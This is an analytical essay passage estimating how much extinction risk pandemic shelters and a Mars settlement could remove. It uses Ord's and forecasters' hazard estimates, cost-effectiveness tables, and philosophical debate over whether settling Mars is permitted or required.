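The American public doesn't appear to see Mars as a substitute for protecting Earth. In a survey of 10,329 adults, Pew Research Center (2023) found that monitoring asteroids was the most popular priority for NASA and monitoring the climate also ranked highly, while relatively few people made sending astronauts to the Moon or Mars a top priority. Space travel might even lead some people to take better care of Earth. Research from the University of Iowa (2025) suggests that awe at Earth's beauty and fragility, combined with information about climate science or renewable energy, can inspire some people to act, though a video can produce that awe without a settlement on Mars.

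Choosing a refuge's residents by lottery, as Jebari proposed for his underground shelter, could reduce the moral hazard because leaders and funders would have no better chance of a place than anyone else. But wealthy funders might then be less willing to pay for the refuge.

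## How much of the total risk of extinction could refuges remove?

Under one well-known set of estimates, a pandemic shelter that opened in five years and a Mars settlement that became independent in 2100 would each remove about 5% or 6% of the total extinction risk up to 2120. Under other estimates, the shelter could be hundreds of times less useful, because forecasters disagree widely about how likely a pandemic is to kill everyone.

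### From one hazard to the total

To estimate how much risk a refuge removes, multiply three chances for each hazard and add up the results:

risk removed = Σ hᵢ × sᵢ × rᵢ.

Here hᵢ is the chance that hazard i kills everyone outside the refuge, sᵢ is the chance that the refuge survives it, and rᵢ is the chance that the survivors last or rebuild. Beckstead's filter uses similar questions but doesn't put numbers on them.

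It is easy to overestimate s. A germ that had already killed submarine crews and isolated islanders would be unusually good at getting past barriers, so a shelter's success against ordinary germs would be weak evidence that it could keep this one out.

The formula also needs two corrections. Some hazards may strike before the refuge is ready, so let tᵢ be the share of a hazard's risk that comes afterwards. The same event may also disable both places, so let βᵢ be the chance of such a common-cause failure. Then

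risk removed = Σ hᵢ × tᵢ × (1 − βᵢ) × sᵢ × rᵢ.

Prevention lowers h instead. If it halves h, a refuge removes only half as much risk. *Extinction of the human species* cites a 2020 model by Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues with three layers of defence: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it spreads, and being resilient enough to survive it. Refuges belong to the last layer.

### A worked example with Ord's estimates

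In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from each major hazard. He put the total at about one in six by 2120, with misaligned AI contributing one in ten, or 60% of the total. Aird (2020) lists most of these figures in a database of such estimates, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* covers the rest.

The last column of the table gives illustrative guesses at the probability, (1 − β) × s in the formula, that an independent Mars settlement would escape each hazard.

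| Hazard | Ord's chance by 2120 | Assumed chance that Mars escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 10% | 5% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 90% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 3.3% | 50% |
| Other human-made risks, such as nanotechnology or a permanent dystopia | 2% | 25% |
| Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage | 0.1% each | 90% |
| Natural pandemics, supervolcanoes | 0.01% each | 90% |
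| Asteroids and comets | 0.0001% | 90% |

The separate risks add up to 19%, more than the overall estimate of one in six, partly because more than one catastrophe could be developing in the same century. The shares below are calculated as fractions of 19%.

Ord's figures also include catastrophes that leave people alive, such as a permanent collapse, so using them for h probably overstates what refuges could do. Ord says each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* finds even that margin surprisingly narrow for such a speculative subject.

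About 93 years of Ord's period remain. Suppose the risk is spread evenly over them. A shelter that opens in five years would cover 95% of that time. If it has a 10% chance of letting the germ in before the doors close, an 80% chance of otherwise surviving, and a 50% chance that its occupants last or rebuild, it removes

3.3% × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 1.1%.

Unlike the cheap plastic bubbles, this has to be a shelter with its own food, power and spare filters.

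For Mars, multiplying the two columns of the table and adding up the results gives 5.96%. If the settlement then has an 80% chance of lasting, and is independent for only the final 20 of the 93 years, it removes

5.96% × 0.8 × 0.215 ≈ 1.0%.

| Case | Time covered | Risk removed | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic shelter ready in five years | 95% | 1.1 percentage points | 6% |
| Mars settlement independent in 2100 | 22% | 1.0 percentage points | 5% |
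| The same settlement, with AI risk excluded | 22% | 0.9 percentage points | 10% |

The shelter protects against only one hazard but removes slightly more risk than the Mars settlement, because it is ready 68 years earlier. Excluding AI risk doubles the share of the total that the settlement removes because the total is smaller, but the amount of risk it removes stays about the same.

### Newer estimates

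In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events). Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear weapons and 0.01% from engineered germs. Their median for all causes was 1%. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, and that the experts' median for all causes was 6%.

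The tournament counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction. A refuge with 1,000 people could therefore save humanity in a case that still counted as extinction, so these forecasts fit h fairly well.

The forecasts are also old, since the forecasters stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When the organisers later asked the superforecasters to assume that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among those who answered.

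Some people put AI risk far higher. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* gives its author's own "weakly-endorsed" chances of an existential catastrophe by 2100, including 50% from AI and 1% from an engineered pandemic. Putting each set of estimates into the same formula gives these results:

| Estimates | AI's part of the total | Removed by the shelter | Removed by Mars if it were independent today |
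|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 10 of 19 points | 1.1 points (6%) | 4.8 points (25%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.38 of 1 point | 0.003 points (0.3%) | 0.29 points (29%) |
| Forum author | 50 of 55 points | 0.3 points (0.6%) | 4.3 points (8%) |

The last column leaves out the timing correction, because a settlement that became independent in 2100 would remove none of the risk before 2100. In the superforecasters' estimates, nearly three quarters of Mars's benefit comes from risk that they included in the total but didn't assign to any listed hazard, which the example treats like Ord's unforeseen risks.

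The shelter's benefit is more than 300 times smaller with the superforecasters' figures than with Ord's. Estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics differ even more. Aird's database includes one by James Fodor of 0.0002% over a century, about 17,000 times lower than Ord's, though Fodor says nobody should take it very seriously. *Extinction of the human species* notes that the philosopher David Thorstad has criticised Ord's pandemic figure as too high.

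In a more recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert attributed 67% of the risk of global catastrophe this century to AI if AI progress by 2030 is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. If AI accounted for the same share of extinction risk, an independent Mars settlement would remove about 19% of the total with rapid progress and 35% with slow progress. These estimates are rough because the survey covered catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, few of which would threaten extinction.

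More discussion may not resolve disagreements about the size of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about the danger from AI. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes an estimate of 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments shouldn't rely on such forecasts at all.

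That criticism also applies to the examples here, which can't show that Mars would remove 5% of the total risk. They are still useful for seeing which assumptions matter. Halving the chance of surviving a nuclear war hardly changes the result on Ord's figures, but a twenty-year delay in reaching independence would remove all of the benefit before 2120.

### Published judgements

Few people have tried to assess refuges against the whole range of risks. Nick D and Rob S started on opposite sides of the debate and co-wrote *Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* (2019). They concluded that shelters on Earth and in space offer very similar protection, with space adding a little at a much higher price.

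A building for 4,000 families would cost an estimated $1 billion, based on the world's largest office building. Transporting a settlement of the same size to Mars would cost an estimated $1.6 billion to $160 billion. That range is scaled down from Musk's estimate of $100 billion to $10 trillion for a self-sustaining city of a million people, but a settlement of 16,000 people might not be self-sustaining.

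The Earth figure is also too low, because it excludes power and food production. William Dempster, the chief engineer of Biosphere 2, said that a habitat that also had to supply its own energy and outside conditions would be "orders of magnitude more challenging".

The advocate of space settlements came to accept that people should build shelters on Earth first. The advocate of Earth shelters then conceded the whole debate, because a government can easily close a shelter when it loses interest, while bringing thousands of settlers home would cost billions.

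Closure is a serious risk. If the pandemic shelter had a 2% chance of closing for good each year, it would be open on average for only about 47% of the 88 years after it was built, and would remove about 0.5 percentage points of risk instead of 1.1. A Mars settlement could be harder to close because bringing settlers home is expensive, but only once it is independent. Until then it would need spare parts from Earth, and nobody is guaranteed to keep sending them.

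A commenter in an online forum used Ord's categories to estimate that a Mars settlement would protect against about a quarter of the total risk. The commenter expected strong protection from pandemics, full protection from climate change, some from nuclear war and none from AI. The example above also gives 25% before the timing correction. The commenter assumed that Mars already had a civilisation able to resettle Earth, so the estimate applies to a finished settlement, not one started now.

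In the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, existential risk researcher Anders Sandberg defends the goal of settling Mars against *The Economist*, which had called Musk's fear of extinction misplaced. Sandberg argues that human-made risks are far higher than natural ones, and that spending "a few billion dollars" to reduce them is reasonable because extinction would also prevent all future generations. Two settled worlds would at least halve the total risk if each faced the same danger and either could survive without the other.

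Sandberg does not claim that Mars is the best use of the money, and accepts that a hostile AI would probably not spare either planet. A few billion dollars would cover only a few per cent of $100 billion, Musk's low estimate for a self-sustaining city, but it could pay for research that makes a settlement more feasible, which is closer to what Sandberg defends.

### Permitted or required?

In *Humans Should Not Colonize Mars* (2017), the philosopher Ian Stoner argues that settlers would wrongly damage Mars, an object of great scientific interest. He doesn't think human survival justifies the damage, because a settlement there would protect people from only a few hazards, and some people would probably survive a large asteroid impact on Earth without one.

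Gottlieb's *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* replies with an imaginary case. Suppose a newly discovered pyramid contains our best chance of curing cancer, but we can reach it only by destroying the pyramid. Gottlieb thinks most people would destroy it even if the cure had only a 30% chance of working. Gottlieb argues that humanity's survival matters more than a cure for cancer, so settling Mars is permissible too.

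The 30% is meant as a cautious estimate of a Mars colony's chance of success. If the worked example used 30% instead of 80%, the risk removed would fall from 1.0 to about 0.4 percentage points. Gottlieb also cites Beckstead's doubts about refuges on Earth as a reason to prefer Mars. But Beckstead's doubts are largely that few disasters would kill everyone except the people in a refuge, which counts against Mars as well.

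To show that settlement is required, Gottlieb says, someone would have to establish a duty to ensure humanity's long-term survival, and then show that Mars is among the feasible projects that make survival most likely. They would also have to weigh other duties and explain why people alive today should bear the cost. Stoner disputes the duty to ensure survival in *Against the Supposed Obligation to Prolong the Human Species* (2024), arguing that a preference for earlier extinction is not incoherent and need not be misanthropic.

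Gottlieb's argument that we are permitted to build a space settlement is convincing if the settlement would noticeably improve humanity's chances of survival. The argument that we are required to build one depends on whether other projects would improve those chances more.

### Is prevention better value?

One way to compare projects is by the cost of lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million. The table below uses Ord's figures and rough assumptions about what each project would achieve.

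| Project | Cost | Assumed effect | Cost per one-in-a-million reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underground pandemic shelter | $20 billion | As in the example | $1.8 million |
| Pandemic defence | $65 billion | One tenth less risk from engineered pandemics | $20 million |
| Mars settlement independent in 2100 | $500 billion to $1 trillion | As in the example | $50–100 million |
| A year's grain for everyone | $450 billion | Half the risk from nuclear war, supervolcanoes and impacts | $800 million |
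| Asteroid-hunting telescope | $1.2 billion | All the remaining risk from impacts | $1.2 billion |

The shelter's price is Jebari's upper figure and excludes decades of running costs. The price of pandemic defence comes from a plan that the White House published in 2021, and the telescope's price is NASA's development budget for NEO Surveyor. The grain costs $250 a tonne, excluding storage.

Asteroid tracking comes last because astronomers have already found about 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre across, which leaves little extinction risk to remove. A new telescope is still useful for finding smaller asteroids that could destroy a city.

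The value of food reserves depends heavily on how much a nuclear war would threaten humanity's future. Aird's database includes a model by David Denkenberger, who studies ways to feed people after such disasters. In his model, the expected loss from nuclear war is about 0.29% of humanity's future potential each year. In Sandberg's version it is 0.051% a year, which over a century is still about fifty times Ord's figure. At Sandberg's rate, halving the loss with stored grain would cost about $18 million for each millionth of humanity's future potential preserved, less than the Mars settlement in the table.

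By this measure the shelter ranks above pandemic defence, contrary to what Beckstead and Open Philanthropy concluded. It would still rank higher unless its combined chance of surviving and rebuilding fell from 36% to about 3%. A drop that large is possible, because the germ would already have got past every other barrier. A lower estimate of pandemic risk would make both projects less cost-effective by the same factor, so it wouldn't change their ranking.

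But the measure leaves out nearly everyone whom prevention would save. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.8% chance that an engineered germ would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Reducing that chance by a tenth would save at least 640,000 lives on average, at a cost of about $100,000 each. American government agencies routinely value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so pandemic defence would be worth paying for even if extinction were impossible, while a shelter for 150 people would offer almost no comparable benefit.

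Preventing an AI catastrophe could matter even more. On Ord's figures, reducing AI risk by a tenth would remove one percentage point, as much as the Mars settlement would. Nobody knows what that reduction in AI risk would cost. When the tournament's organisers asked how to divide extra money among the risks, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters considered extinction from AI unlikely.

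### The very long view

Mars does badly in these examples mainly because Ord's period ends twenty years after the settlement becomes independent. The same settlement would be independent for about 93% of the next thousand years.

Natural disasters also matter more over long periods. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates a limit on the yearly chance of natural extinction from the fact that our species has lasted at least 200,000 years. If that chance had been one in 14,000, the odds of surviving so long would have been less than one in a million. The paper concludes that the yearly chance is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000.

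At one in 87,000, the risk is only 0.1% in a century but 11% in 10,000 years and 68% in 100,000. A pair of independent worlds could do much better if each could resettle the other. Let p be the yearly chance of losing either world, T the number of years needed to resettle it, and c the yearly chance of losing both at once. The yearly chance of extinction is then roughly

c + 2p²T.

With p at one in 87,000, T at 1,000 years and c at zero, this is about one in 3.8 million, or 1/44 of the risk for one world. Refuges on Earth can't provide all of this protection, because some rare events could make the whole planet uninhabitable, and the ageing Sun eventually will. But settling another world doesn't reduce c. If AI or a war between the worlds could destroy both, that risk might soon outweigh the gain.

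A lasting reduction in risk is also worth more than a temporary one. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, builds on a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In its simplest form, every century has the same value v and the same risk r, so the expected value of the future is

v × (1 − r) / r.

If r is one in six, that equals five centuries. A shelter that removed 6% of the risk for this century only would add 0.06 centuries, and one that people maintained forever would add about 0.4 centuries. A settlement that reduced the risk by a quarter in every century after this one would add about 1.7 centuries.

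In the same model, removing all of this century's risk adds only one century of value, whether that risk is one in six or one in a thousand, because later centuries remain as dangerous as before. Thorstad concludes that high estimates of risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it.

This changes if the present is unusually dangerous and later centuries are much safer. If the risk fell to 0.1% per century from the next century on, removing one percentage point of risk now would add about ten centuries of expected value. But the refuge would have to be ready during the dangerous period, so an early shelter or prevention would be better than a settlement that becomes independent in 2100. The long-term case for settlement is strongest if humanity faces dangers for many centuries and most of them can reach only one world.

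It also requires giving future lives nearly full weight. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a benefit in 2100 counts for about half as much as one today, and a benefit in a thousand years counts for less than a twenty-thousandth as much. Sandberg argues against discounting lives merely because they are far in the future, while Gottlieb leaves open whether our preference for the near future is rational.

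Someone who gives future lives full weight might still wait to build a settlement. A fifty-year delay would lose only 5% of the protection over a thousand years, and the settlement might be much cheaper by then. Sandberg suggests that learning how to plan for the long term may be a higher priority now than settling Mars. Gottlieb objects to this kind of delay, arguing that nobody should wait until death is near to buy insurance, and a settlement that takes decades to build would be useless against an asteroid found ten years before impact.
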